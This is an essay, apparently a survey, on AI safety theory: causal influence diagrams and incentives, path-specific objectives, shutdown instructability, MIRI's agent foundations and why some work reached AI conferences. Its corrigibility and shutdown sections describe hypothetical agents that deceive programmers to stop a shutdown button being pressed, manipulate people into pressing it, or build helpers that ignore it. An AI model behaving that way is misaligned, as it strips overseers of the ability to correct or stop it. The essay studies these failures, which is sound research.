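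Everitt and colleagues remove the incentive to influence the user's opinions by rewarding the system for the clicks *predicted* by a separately trained model of her original preferences. Her influenced opinions then have no arrow leading to utility. In the example, the prediction for a calm user is 0.4 for the apolitical post and 0.3 for the political one, so the system shows the apolitical post. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, and therefore to find posts she would like.

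This works only if the model predicts what the *original* user would click. If its training data come from people who have already scrolled through a hundred provocative posts, its predictions will reflect the effect of those posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it by itself.

Without the incentive, the system no longer gains by influencing her opinions, though any post may still influence them as a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects such incentives with a formal definition of intention and proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility.

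The other example in *Agent Incentives* is a university that predicts applicants' grades. In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects her grades. Gender affects neither. The system observes school and gender but not race, yet it has a response incentive on race and none on gender. Every optimal policy would therefore treat some students differently if their race were different, which is one definition of unfairness. Removing the school data removes the incentive. It also gives race a value of information that it lacked before, so a designer who later added a variable correlated with race would bring back the problem.

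### What the theorems guarantee

Each of the four tests is *sound* and *complete*. Soundness means that if a graph fails the test, no model with that graph has the incentive, whatever its functions and probabilities. Completeness means that if a graph passes, at least one model with that graph has the incentive. So no test that uses only the graph could correctly rule out an incentive in more cases.

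Soundness is easy to prove for the instrumental control incentive. If no directed path runs from the decision through X to utility, then either the decision doesn't affect X or X doesn't affect utility. In both cases, replacing X with the value it would have had under another decision leaves utility unchanged.

Proving completeness requires building a model that has the incentive. For value of information in the simplest graph, X can be a coin toss, with a reward of 1 if the agent names the side that came up. The agent always gets 1 if it sees the coin and averages 0.5 if it doesn't. Longer and more complicated paths need a more elaborate version of this model, in which the other observations are like a coded message and X is the key.

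A graph that passes the test shows only that the incentive is possible. If opinions had no effect on clicks in the table of invented numbers, the graph would still pass, but there would be no incentive. The method is therefore better at ruling out an incentive than at showing that one exists.

Other researchers were already interested in these questions. Value of information dates from the 1960s, and earlier authors had shown that the test for it was sound. A 1999 paper tried to prove that the test was also complete, but the proof failed. After Everitt and colleagues posted their own proof as a preprint in 2019, Elias Bareinboim's causal inference group independently reached the same result in two papers. So at least one of the four theorems had an audience that didn't depend on interest in AI safety. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the wider field, also summarised the incentive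 concepts.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. The theorems cover only a single decision, and they assume that there is one agent, that it acts optimally, and that the graph is correct. Many of the arrows follow from how the designers built the system and its objective, which makes the graph easier to get right. But the graph cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, and it poorly represents causal relationships that change over time.

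### More decisions, more agents and unknown graphs

Most agents make more than one decision. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extended one of the four tests to any number of decisions. Deleting one useless information link can make another useless, so the test repeats the deletion until no useless links are left. An observation can have value for a decision if and only if its link remains.

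The theorem applies to "soluble" diagrams, in which the agent can always find the best rule for a decision without knowing what rules it followed earlier. Agents that remember everything meet this condition, and so do some that forget. The theorem doesn't cover an agent's memory of its own past decisions. Such a memory can pass the test and still have no value, because the agent could have fixed the earlier decision in advance and would not need to look it up. The proof required new techniques because a construction that makes information valuable to one decision may fail when the path runs through another decision.

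Causal games allow for more than one agent, each with its own decision and utility nodes. An equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, replaces the optimal policy. The timing of an intervention now matters, because agents can adapt to one made before they choose their policies but not to one made afterwards.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used this difference to address the problem of the unknown graph. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter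 usually puts the cheese on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Kenton and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. Under certain assumptions, it can identify which nodes are decisions and which are utilities from the results of experiments that alter how each variable works. Oddly, under this definition a thermostat is not an agent, but a thermostat together with the engineers who would have designed it differently is one. Likewise, a trained policy whose parameters no longer change is usually not an agent, while the training process that produced it is. Kenton and colleagues also compare their definition with several from online forums and find that it closely matches one by MIRI's Scott Garrabrant, who describes agents as ways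 for the future to influence the past.

### Removing an incentive by design

The redesigned recommender is a special case of a more general method that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) present in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to do harm by manipulating. Political beliefs are an example. They train the agent only on the effects its actions have on reward that don't pass through the delicate part. To calculate these, they score each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour.

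In their simplest test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a man is standing on the short route, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects 10. The agent with the path-specific objective scores the short route as if the man were still there, so pushing him doesn't raise its score, and it takes the long route for 1. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short route.

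Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users' preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, the recommendations were about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. The method makes an agent safe only if its side effects on the delicate part are harmless, which is hard to prove. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't measure the effects the method has to subtract, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

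### A causal definition of safe shutdown

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, took up the problem that MIRI had posed in *Corrigibility*. Their paper appeared at UAI. They model shutdown as a chain: the agent acts, the human decides whether to ask for shutdown, the agent responds, it does or does not shut down, and the human gains or loses. This allows for things that the off-switch game leaves out. The agent may manipulate the human before she decides, or build other agents that go on running after it has stopped. Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

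- Obedience: it shuts down whenever the human asks, which in symbols is P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1.
- Vigilance: it ensures that she does ask whenever, given what she knows, she should expect to be worse off if it continues.
- Caution: shutting it down would not leave her below a neutral level of utility, set at zero.

The last condition is needed because an agent could otherwise make itself indispensable. A human who would suffer badly without the agent has no reason to switch it off, however vigilant she is.

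Such an agent gives the human an expected utility of at least zero. Whenever letting it continue would be worse than shutting it down, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. She therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution means that always shutting down would give her an expected utility of at least zero. Carey and Everitt also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a formal version of human control, which requires that the agent would still leave her no worse off than shutdown if her values and instructions changed, as long as the change didn't make her less vigilant.

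None of the earlier proposals that Carey and Everitt examined meets their definition without strong assumptions. An agent with MIRI's indifference terms may create helpers that ignore the off switch. An assistance-game robot may disregard the human if it starts with the wrong beliefs about what she could want. Carey and Everitt's own algorithm, which maximises reward subject to the three conditions, does meet the definition. But vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the human's true utility function, and they point out that anyone who had that function could just tell the agent to maximise it. Their definition still provides a precise target, and methods such as debate between AI advisers or penalties for irreversible effects might come close to it.

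### What a capable agent must have learned

Real systems are not optimal, so *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that merely does well, even after its environment changes. The paper proves that an approximate causal model of the original environment can be recovered from the agent's choices in all the changed ones. The closer the agent's utility is to optimal, the more accurate the model, and for an optimal agent it is exact. In the paper's example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment that she must take into account. If she can do this for any treatment without retraining, she must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

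The assumptions are demanding. The agent has to cope with every change of a certain type to any variable that matters, and its decision must not affect the environment. The second condition allows diagnosis and prediction but excludes Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which actions change the state.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that do act on their environment. Here the agent has to achieve different goals in one environment, where a goal may be a sequence of up to n subgoals. Suppose that on every such goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another, and the error is limited by

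|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for sequences of 101 subgoals and about 0.007 for sequences of 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can manage long enough sequences.

The proof extracts the model by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, one might ask a robot to try a sticky door 100 times and get it open either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. The option it pursues shows roughly how often it expects the door to open, and changing the threshold narrows the estimate. The method requires only the agent's choices, not access to its internal workings.

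The main assumption is that the agent meets this standard of success in a finite, fully observed environment whose rules never change and where it can reach any state from any other. Richens and colleagues prove that the theorem does not extend to agents with only immediate goals, because such an agent can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities. They also tested the extraction on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the assumption, but the average error was low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

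Richens and colleagues point out that a policy can contain a world model without using it to plan. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate the environments that AI agents work in, draws a broader lesson from the theorem, citing it as establishing that general-purpose agents need a world model. Language agents rarely see their whole environment, so the 2025 proof doesn't strictly apply to them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses that gap.

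## What MIRI's agent theory tries to prove

Researchers who use assistance games and causal influence diagrams mostly take for granted what an agent is, which actions it can take and what makes one of them best. MIRI's researchers thought these ideas were still too muddled to use in making a powerful AI system safe. Nate Soares, writing for MIRI in 2018, called the remedy "deconfusion", meaning reaching the point where people can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

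His example is infinity. At ten, he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and wondered what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By 20 he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had worked hard to develop, and he could use Georg Cantor's ideas without being as clever as Cantor.

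Soares thought "optimization" was still as poorly understood as infinity was in 1700. For example, a Go program reasons about a board, while a hunter-gatherer who believes in forest spirits reasons, however badly, about the real world. Some dangers seem to arise only with reasoning about the real world, but Soares could not say precisely how the two kinds of reasoning differ.

MIRI did not expect its theorems to tell engineers how to build a safe system. Soares repeated Yudkowsky's comparison to people trying to land on the Moon before they have calculus or Newton's mechanics. On this view, a result can be a success without making any program work better, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge. Soares conceded that, for the time being, the case for such progress rested mostly on abstract arguments.

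### The research agenda

MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014, and used the name "highly reliable agent design" (HRAD) for the part about reasoning and decisions. Daniel Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, gave a short summary of it. Dewey led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety at the time. His list, which he did not mean to be complete, has four topics:

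- *Epistemology*: a formal theory of learning for a system that is itself part of the physical world it is learning about, and that other agents may be simulating.
- *Decision theory*: a rule for choosing well when the agent's decision is logically tied to other things in the world, such as copies of the agent or someone who can predict it. Nobody should be able to profit by threatening an agent that follows the rule.
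- *Logical uncertainty*: a theory of probability for statements that follow from what the agent already believes, but that would take too long to work out.
- *Vingean reflection*: a way to reason reliably about similar agents, including ones with far more computing power, without simulating them.

Ideally, the answers would together give a full description of a system that pursues a goal in the world and explain why no other description would work. The description would leave out efficiency. Dewey thought it might look like a modified version of AIXI.

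### AIXI and the agent inside its world

AIXI is an ideal learning agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It does not know what environment it is in, so it considers every computer program that could be producing what it sees. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its rule for choosing an action aₖ at step k, which is to pick the one that achieves

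max over aₖ, Σ over (oₖ, rₖ), …, max over aₘ, Σ over (oₘ, rₘ) of [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here o and r are observations and rewards, and m is the last step. The final sum covers every program q that would produce those observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. AIXI therefore plans through the last step, averages over possible observations and rewards, and gives simpler explanations more weight.

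Suppose only two programs fit what AIXI has seen so far, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. Suppose also that going left earns a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, while going right earns 0 and 3. The expected reward is then 0.8 for left and 0.6 for right, so AIXI goes left.

Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI is uncomputable, because some of the candidate programs run forever without producing their next output, and no general method can identify them.

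This makes AIXI a poor model of an agent inside its world. It considers only computable environments, so none of them can contain AIXI itself or a second AIXI. It also assumes that nothing in the environment can alter how it chooses. It could learn that its rewards stop when someone pours water on a certain computer, but it could not represent the water changing its own reasoning. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist" for this reason. The most direct repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions in the same way it predicts its observations. According to the paper, researchers had usually assumed that this would fail but had not proved it, and the paper's own results are mixed.

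Demski and Garrabrant call an agent *embedded* if it has no clear boundary with its environment, is smaller than that environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. They divide the difficulties into four problems: how such an agent should make decisions, how it can model a world larger than itself, how it can build a smarter successor that pursues the original agent's goals, and how it can prevent its own parts from working against it.

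MIRI's example of the first difficulty is an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. It knows its own program. It searches for a proof that taking $5 would earn more than taking $10, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Such a proof exists, although it seems obvious that none could. To construct it, let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0".

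1. Suppose that there is a proof of P. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. P is then true. The first half is plainly true, and the second half is true because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent's own logic can prove this.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, states that if a system can prove "a proof of P would make P true", then it can prove P.
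5. The proof therefore exists, and the agent takes the $5.

Giving the agent more time to think does not help, because it makes the mistake only when it has plenty of time. This problem does not arise in a causal influence diagram, where no function determines the decision until the agent picks a policy, so there is nothing to prove about the decision in advance.

*Embedded Agency* is an informal survey that names the problems without solving them. It gives examples like this one, which are precise enough to show that the problems are real.

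### Logical induction

Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might sensibly give a 10% chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory does not allow this. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the theory requires a reasoner to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for assigning such probabilities that a reasoner with limited time can meet.

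They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives a statement a probability of 0.75 must buy or sell shares in it at 75 cents. The other parts of the definition are:

- A *deductive process* releases a growing list of theorems. Dₙ is the list on day n.
- A *trader* produces a trading strategy for each day. It is *efficiently computable* if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. The amounts it buys and sells must vary continuously with the prices.
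- A *plausible* value of the trader's holdings on day n is their value under some way of labelling every statement true or false that is consistent with Dₙ.

A trader *exploits* the market if the plausible values of its holdings, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. Roughly, it can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit.

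Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50 by then and gains 50 cents on every share. After 1,000 days it is $500 ahead, and its profit never stops growing. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. If it is provable that at least one of two statements is true, and shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents, then ten shares of each cost $5 and are together worth at least $10.

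This criterion implies that a logical inductor's price for any statement must eventually settle, because if the price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high for 20 cents each time. Garrabrant and colleagues use similar arguments to show that the final prices are logically consistent. They also show that a logical inductor can spot patterns among theorems long before it could check them one by one, and that it learns to assign about a 10% chance to a late digit of π being 7, as long as there is no quick way to predict such digits.

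The main theorem is that a logical inductor exists for any deductive process, and that a program can compute its prices. Finding these prices is difficult because they depend on what the traders will do, which depends on the prices. For example, if a statement is true only when its own price is below 50 cents, traders would buy at any lower price and sell at 50 cents or more. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would be stable. But traders must use continuous strategies, and a continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do nothing at some price in between. The algorithm combines the traders into a single "supertrader", taking more of them into account each day, and searches for prices at which the supertrader has no reason to trade.

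*Logical Induction* defines a criterion and proves that it can be met by constructing an algorithm that meets it. The criterion resembles the classic requirement that a rational person's beliefs should not let a bookmaker make a sure profit from her, but here the bookmaker also has limited time. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses its resources badly and doesn't make decisions, and its good behaviour is guaranteed only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes.

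### Reflective oracles

In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are ordinary programs with unlimited time, and each can read the other's code. If each could predict the other, the first would always match the second and the second would always differ from the first, which is impossible. If each simply ran the other's code, both would run forever.

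Game theory solves this by letting players randomise, but it treats them as special objects outside the world that programs describe. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, wanted agents that could treat other agents of equal power as an ordinary part of their environment. They imagined a device that any program can consult, called an oracle. It takes a program M and a probability p, and answers 1 or 0:

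- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

M may also consult the oracle, even about itself. A program could ask whether it is more likely than not to output 1, and then do the opposite. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below a half, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 1, which contradicts q being below a half. The reverse argument rules out any q above a half. The oracle must therefore answer at random with equal chances, which avoids the contradiction.

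An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, can use the oracle to choose between them. Let u(0) and u(1) be the utility of what each action leads to, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program that works out what would happen after each action and outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

The agent asks the oracle whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is more than a half, and takes the answer as its action. If actions 0 and 1 are worth 0.6 and 0.8, the probability is 0.6 and the agent takes action 1. The agent never runs the program, so it can't get stuck in a loop, even if the program contains other agents that are consulting the oracle about that agent.

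Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each chooses heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle. Any Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle.

Their proof that reflective oracles exist uses a generalised form of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, the theorem John Nash used to show that equilibria exist. It gives no general method for finding an oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) provides a method, using a program that searches through partial oracles, each of which answers a finite number of questions to a limited accuracy. The program can check any partial oracle in finite time, and it extends the ones that pass. Its answers approach those of a true reflective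 oracle.

Reflective oracles are limit-computable but not computable. If a program could compute an oracle's answers, a second program could use it to calculate what the oracle would answer about the second program, then do the opposite without any randomness, making the oracle's answer wrong.

Researchers still use reflective oracles. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call them a "landmark mathematical construction" and use them to describe agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Two identical agents of this kind can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because each treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. Hutter is a co-author, so the paper comes partly from the same circle of researchers, but most of its authors work at Google, which shows that a large AI company has found a use for the theory.

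### How much of this is computable

Logical induction, a part of MIRI's agent theory, is computable, although people often claim that all of the theory is uncomputable. Garrabrant and colleagues put computability first on their list of what a theory of logical uncertainty should provide, and they reject an earlier proposal, which Hutter co-wrote, because no program can even approximate it. AIXI is uncomputable, but it is Hutter's, and Demski and Garrabrant use it mainly for contrast.

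Reflective oracles are uncomputable in general, but some restricted cases are computable. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for a finite set of n questions, where each program consults the oracle at most B times and only about questions in the set, solving an ordinary game with n(2B + 1) players gives suitable answers. For the program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, the game has only three players.

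It would be fairer to complain that these results are impractical.

### Corrigibility

MIRI's work on shutdown raises no such difficulty, since its model has only a few steps and a finite number of options. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, consider an agent that takes an action, sees whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts once more. The programmers have a utility function for normal operation, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function that meets five conditions:

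1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues U_N.

The simplest approach is to have the agent maximize U_N when nobody has pressed the button and U_S when somebody has. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5, and the agent can prevent this by deceiving them, which lowers the value of normal operation to 9. If shutting down is worth c, leaving the programmers alone has an expected value of 5 + 0.5c, so the agent deceives them whenever c is below 8. If c is above 10, it would rather get them to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

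*Utility indifference*, a technique of Armstrong's, adjusts the reward for shutdown so that the agent never prefers one case to the other. After a first action a₁, the agent receives U_S plus a correction if someone presses the button. The correction is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

Both cases now have the same expected utility. The agent still shuts down when told to, because the correction does not depend on its second action, and it will not give up any expected utility to make the button more or less likely to be pressed. Soares and colleagues then show two ways this fails.

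The agent has no incentive to ensure that anything it builds will shut down, because the correction term offsets any resulting loss under U_S, the utility function that rewards shutdown. If it is writing software for heavy machinery, it will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button.

It also acts as though nobody will ever press the button. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, the expected value is 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value *given that the button isn't pressed* is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm and shuts itself down half the time, which breaks the third condition.

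Soares and colleagues thought that a different treatment of hypothetical choices might fix the problem with the coin, but that the problem with the machinery was more fundamental. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser until someone presses the button will not make sacrifices to keep the button working, so the fourth and fifth conditions are in tension. Even "shut down" is hard to define for an agent halfway through constructing a building. They concluded that a solution "does not yet exist" and that it might require giving up utility maximisation.

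"Corrigibility" also considers making the agent uncertain about its utility function, which the off-switch game later used to give a robot a reason to defer, but it expresses doubt that this would lead to a general solution. In its example, programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to be able to correct it by complaining. The system is unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and is keen to find out. But it never doubts the instruction itself, so it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

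*Corrigibility* contains proofs, but its main contribution is to name a problem and set conditions for testing proposed solutions. Researchers outside MIRI have since tested proposals against those conditions. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Goldstein and Robinson propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that this could work despite Soares and colleagues' warning that such a system would manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button.

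## The view that familiar formalisms and usable algorithms made the difference

On this view, the papers from Berkeley and the causal incentives group were published at AI conferences for two reasons. They used mathematics that AI researchers already knew, so reviewers could judge them as part of existing lines of research, and they gave readers a method they could run. Familiarity and usability don't always go together. MIRI's 2015 paper on proof checking had working code, but in a field far from machine learning, and a planning problem can be familiar and still too large for any computer to solve.

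### What an existing literature provides

The causal incentives group sees the familiarity of its formalism as an advantage. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a blog post about two years of the group's work, Everitt, Carey and colleagues write that their diagrams "build on well-researched topics like causality and influence diagrams", which let them use thinking that others had already done.

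In the comments under the post, for example, a reader called Ilya noticed that the group was interested in policies that operate along only some causal paths, and sent links to two papers. The group replied that one of them looked relevant to something they were doing in a different context, and credited "speaking the same language". Ilya also had a paper coming out at UAI, so he was the kind of person a conference might ask to review the group's work.

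The CIRL paper had the same advantage. Ten of its 26 references are to papers from AAAI, IJCAI, UAI, the International Conference on Machine Learning or the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show how earlier work fits into their game. Ordinary IRL is the robot's best response to a human who acts as if she were alone. A 2014 model of an assistant helping someone with a hidden goal is a special case in which θ specifies the goal. A 2012 method for choosing what to show a learner is an approximate strategy for the human.

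Even the coordinator that turns the game into a POMDP comes from a general theorem, which Nayyar and colleagues published in a control theory journal in 2013. In the general case, the coordinator has to allow for everything each player might have seen. If a player makes one of four private observations at each step, there are over a million possible histories after ten steps. In CIRL, θ is the only private information, so the number of possibilities never grows. A reviewer who knew the general theorem could quickly see what the special case added.

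The literature also provided existing methods for the paper to improve on. Its result about expert demonstrations challenged an assumption behind many IRL algorithms, and the robot in its navigation experiment ran one of them, maximum-entropy IRL, which dated from 2008. The paper's surviving reviews are better evidence than its reference list of what reviewers valued.

*Agent Incentives* is even more explicit about its predecessors. Everitt and colleagues begin by listing what each theorem adds to earlier work. They also explain what was wrong with Nielsen and Jensen's 1999 criterion for value of information. Under that criterion, an observation has value only if it still carries information about utility once the agent knows all its observations, including that one. Taken literally, this would make an applicant's high school useless to the grade predictor, because someone who already knows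 the school learns nothing from hearing it again.

The 1999 proof had another gap, because it showed that utility depends on the observation but not that *expected* utility does. Suppose a bet pays $5 if a coin lands heads, and either nothing or $10, with equal chances, if it lands tails. The payoff depends on the coin, but its expected value is $5 either way, so an agent that maximises expected money gains nothing from knowing how the coin landed. A reviewer can compare a correction like this with the original paper and decide whether it works.

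The new concepts in *Agent Incentives* also resembled existing ones. The definition of unfairness in the grade example comes from a 2017 NIPS paper by Kusner and colleagues. Such unfairness requires a directed path from the sensitive attribute to the decision. Testing for that path flags both race and gender, because the predictor sees each applicant's gender, but the response incentive test flags only race, because an optimal predictor can ignore gender. The new test therefore identifies unfairness that the objective encourages. Both tests use the same diagram, so a reader can compare them directly.

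Another paper by the group, on games with several agents, challenged the standard practice of drawing a game as a tree. In its example, a shop that knows its own stock level charges full or half price, and a customer who knows how much he wants the product decides whether to buy. Because neither knows what the other knows, no part of the tree forms a separate smaller game. In the group's diagram, the customer's decision does form one, because at any given price the shop's stock makes no difference to him. This rules out a threat to buy only at a discount, which is empty when the customer really wants the product, since he is then better off paying full price than going without. The usual analysis of the tree allows that threat. The diagram is also smaller than the tree and often quicker to solve.

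### Papers that must introduce their own question

Nate Soares writes in a footnote to the 2018 post announcing MIRI's disclosure policy that his main discomfort with academic publishing is that there "appears to be no venue in AI" for a paper whose result is that its authors used to be confused about something and are now a little less so. Part of the trouble is that a statement that clears up a confusion usually sounds obvious once someone has made it. He also apologises for his own academic papers, which he thinks do a bad job of explaining what he had been confused about. A reviewer of such a paper would see a theorem without learning what problem motivated it.

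This is one author's impression, and it may reflect his own reluctance as much as the behavior of reviewers. But *Logical Induction* illustrates what he had in mind. It begins with two reasons you might be unsure what a computer will output even though you know its program. You may not have seen the input, which you could resolve by observing it, or you may not have had time to work out what the program does with it, which you could resolve by thinking longer. After introducing the problem, Garrabrant and colleagues admit that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution".

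Logical uncertainty was not a new question. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), the short version of the paper, traces it back at least to I. J. Good in 1950 and cites later work by Savage, Hacking and Gaifman. Research on logical uncertainty is therefore almost fifty years older than research on IRL. The long version also discusses related work in AI, including Markov logic networks, which combine logic with probability, and research on how a program should decide what to think about next, some of it by Stuart Russell.

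The subject lacked a shared task on which to compare methods. The short version lists twelve properties that a good reasoner should have, most of them from earlier authors. For example, a reasoner should not be certain of a mathematical claim without proof, and if it knows something, it should know that it knows it. Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical inductors to have two of these properties, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that the other ten follow. I find that impressive, but to be impressed, reviewers would first have to agree that this was the right list.

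This field also had no obvious existing method to outperform. To reason about a program, a Markov logic network would need a node for every intermediate state of the program on every input, which Garrabrant and colleagues say is not much easier than running the program. IRL researchers can measure how much reward the robot lost, but this field had no comparable measure.

The familiarity argument is therefore stronger if it is about whether reviewers can recognise an improvement, however old the question is. The short version did appear in 2017 at a peer-reviewed conference on rationality and knowledge, where reviewers were more likely to know the older literature.

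Both of the other groups also published new questions. The CIRL paper proposes its own definition of the value alignment problem, and introduces it with the story of King Midas and a 1960 warning from Norbert Wiener. *Agent Incentives* formally defines two kinds of incentive for the first time. In a sense it reports the kind of progress Soares wanted to report, which is becoming less confused about a concept, in this case "incentive". This weakens his complaint, because it shows that AI conferences do accept conceptual clarification, at least when it comes with theorems about something reviewers already study.

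*Logical Induction* could have emphasized its links to machine learning more. Its algorithm resembles ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of many "experts" and give more weight to the accurate ones. Unlike these experts, the algorithm's traders needn't predict anything, since they can profit from inconsistent prices without knowing what the claims mean. The comparison might have given machine learning researchers a natural way into the subject, but it comes on page 67.

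### What a reader could run

The graphical tests in *Agent Incentives* are easy to use because a program only has to trace paths through the diagram. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a free Python library that carries out all four tests. The user enters the grade-prediction diagram as a list of seven arrows and names the decision and the utility. One function then lists the nodes that could have value of information: the high school, the student's education and the grade itself. Another command deletes an arrow, so the user can check how a redesign changes the incentives. Familiarity also helped, since Fox and colleagues built the library on top of an existing one for Bayesian networks.

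*Agent Incentives* mentions the software in only one sentence, so the software probably did little to persuade the AAAI reviewers. They could apply the paper's tests by hand, which may have mattered more.

The usability of CIRL is easier to overstate. The reduction lets researchers apply general POMDP algorithms, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the reduced problem "may still be very challenging". In their own navigation experiment, they chose demonstrations with an approximate rule rather than a POMDP solver. The reduction proved useful later because it gave researchers a slow but widely understood method to speed up. The 2018 paper on Bellman updates took this standard method as its baseline and easily beat it.

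Logical induction also has a precise algorithm, but it is too slow to use in practice. On day n it goes through possible sets of prices one by one and checks each set against every way of labelling the traded statements true or false. It stops when it finds prices at which the supertrader cannot gain more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars under any labelling. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never exceeds 1, the supertrader cannot make more than a dollar in total. But 30 statements have over a billion labellings, and the algorithm may have to check them all for many sets of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a definite running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm considers traders and prices.

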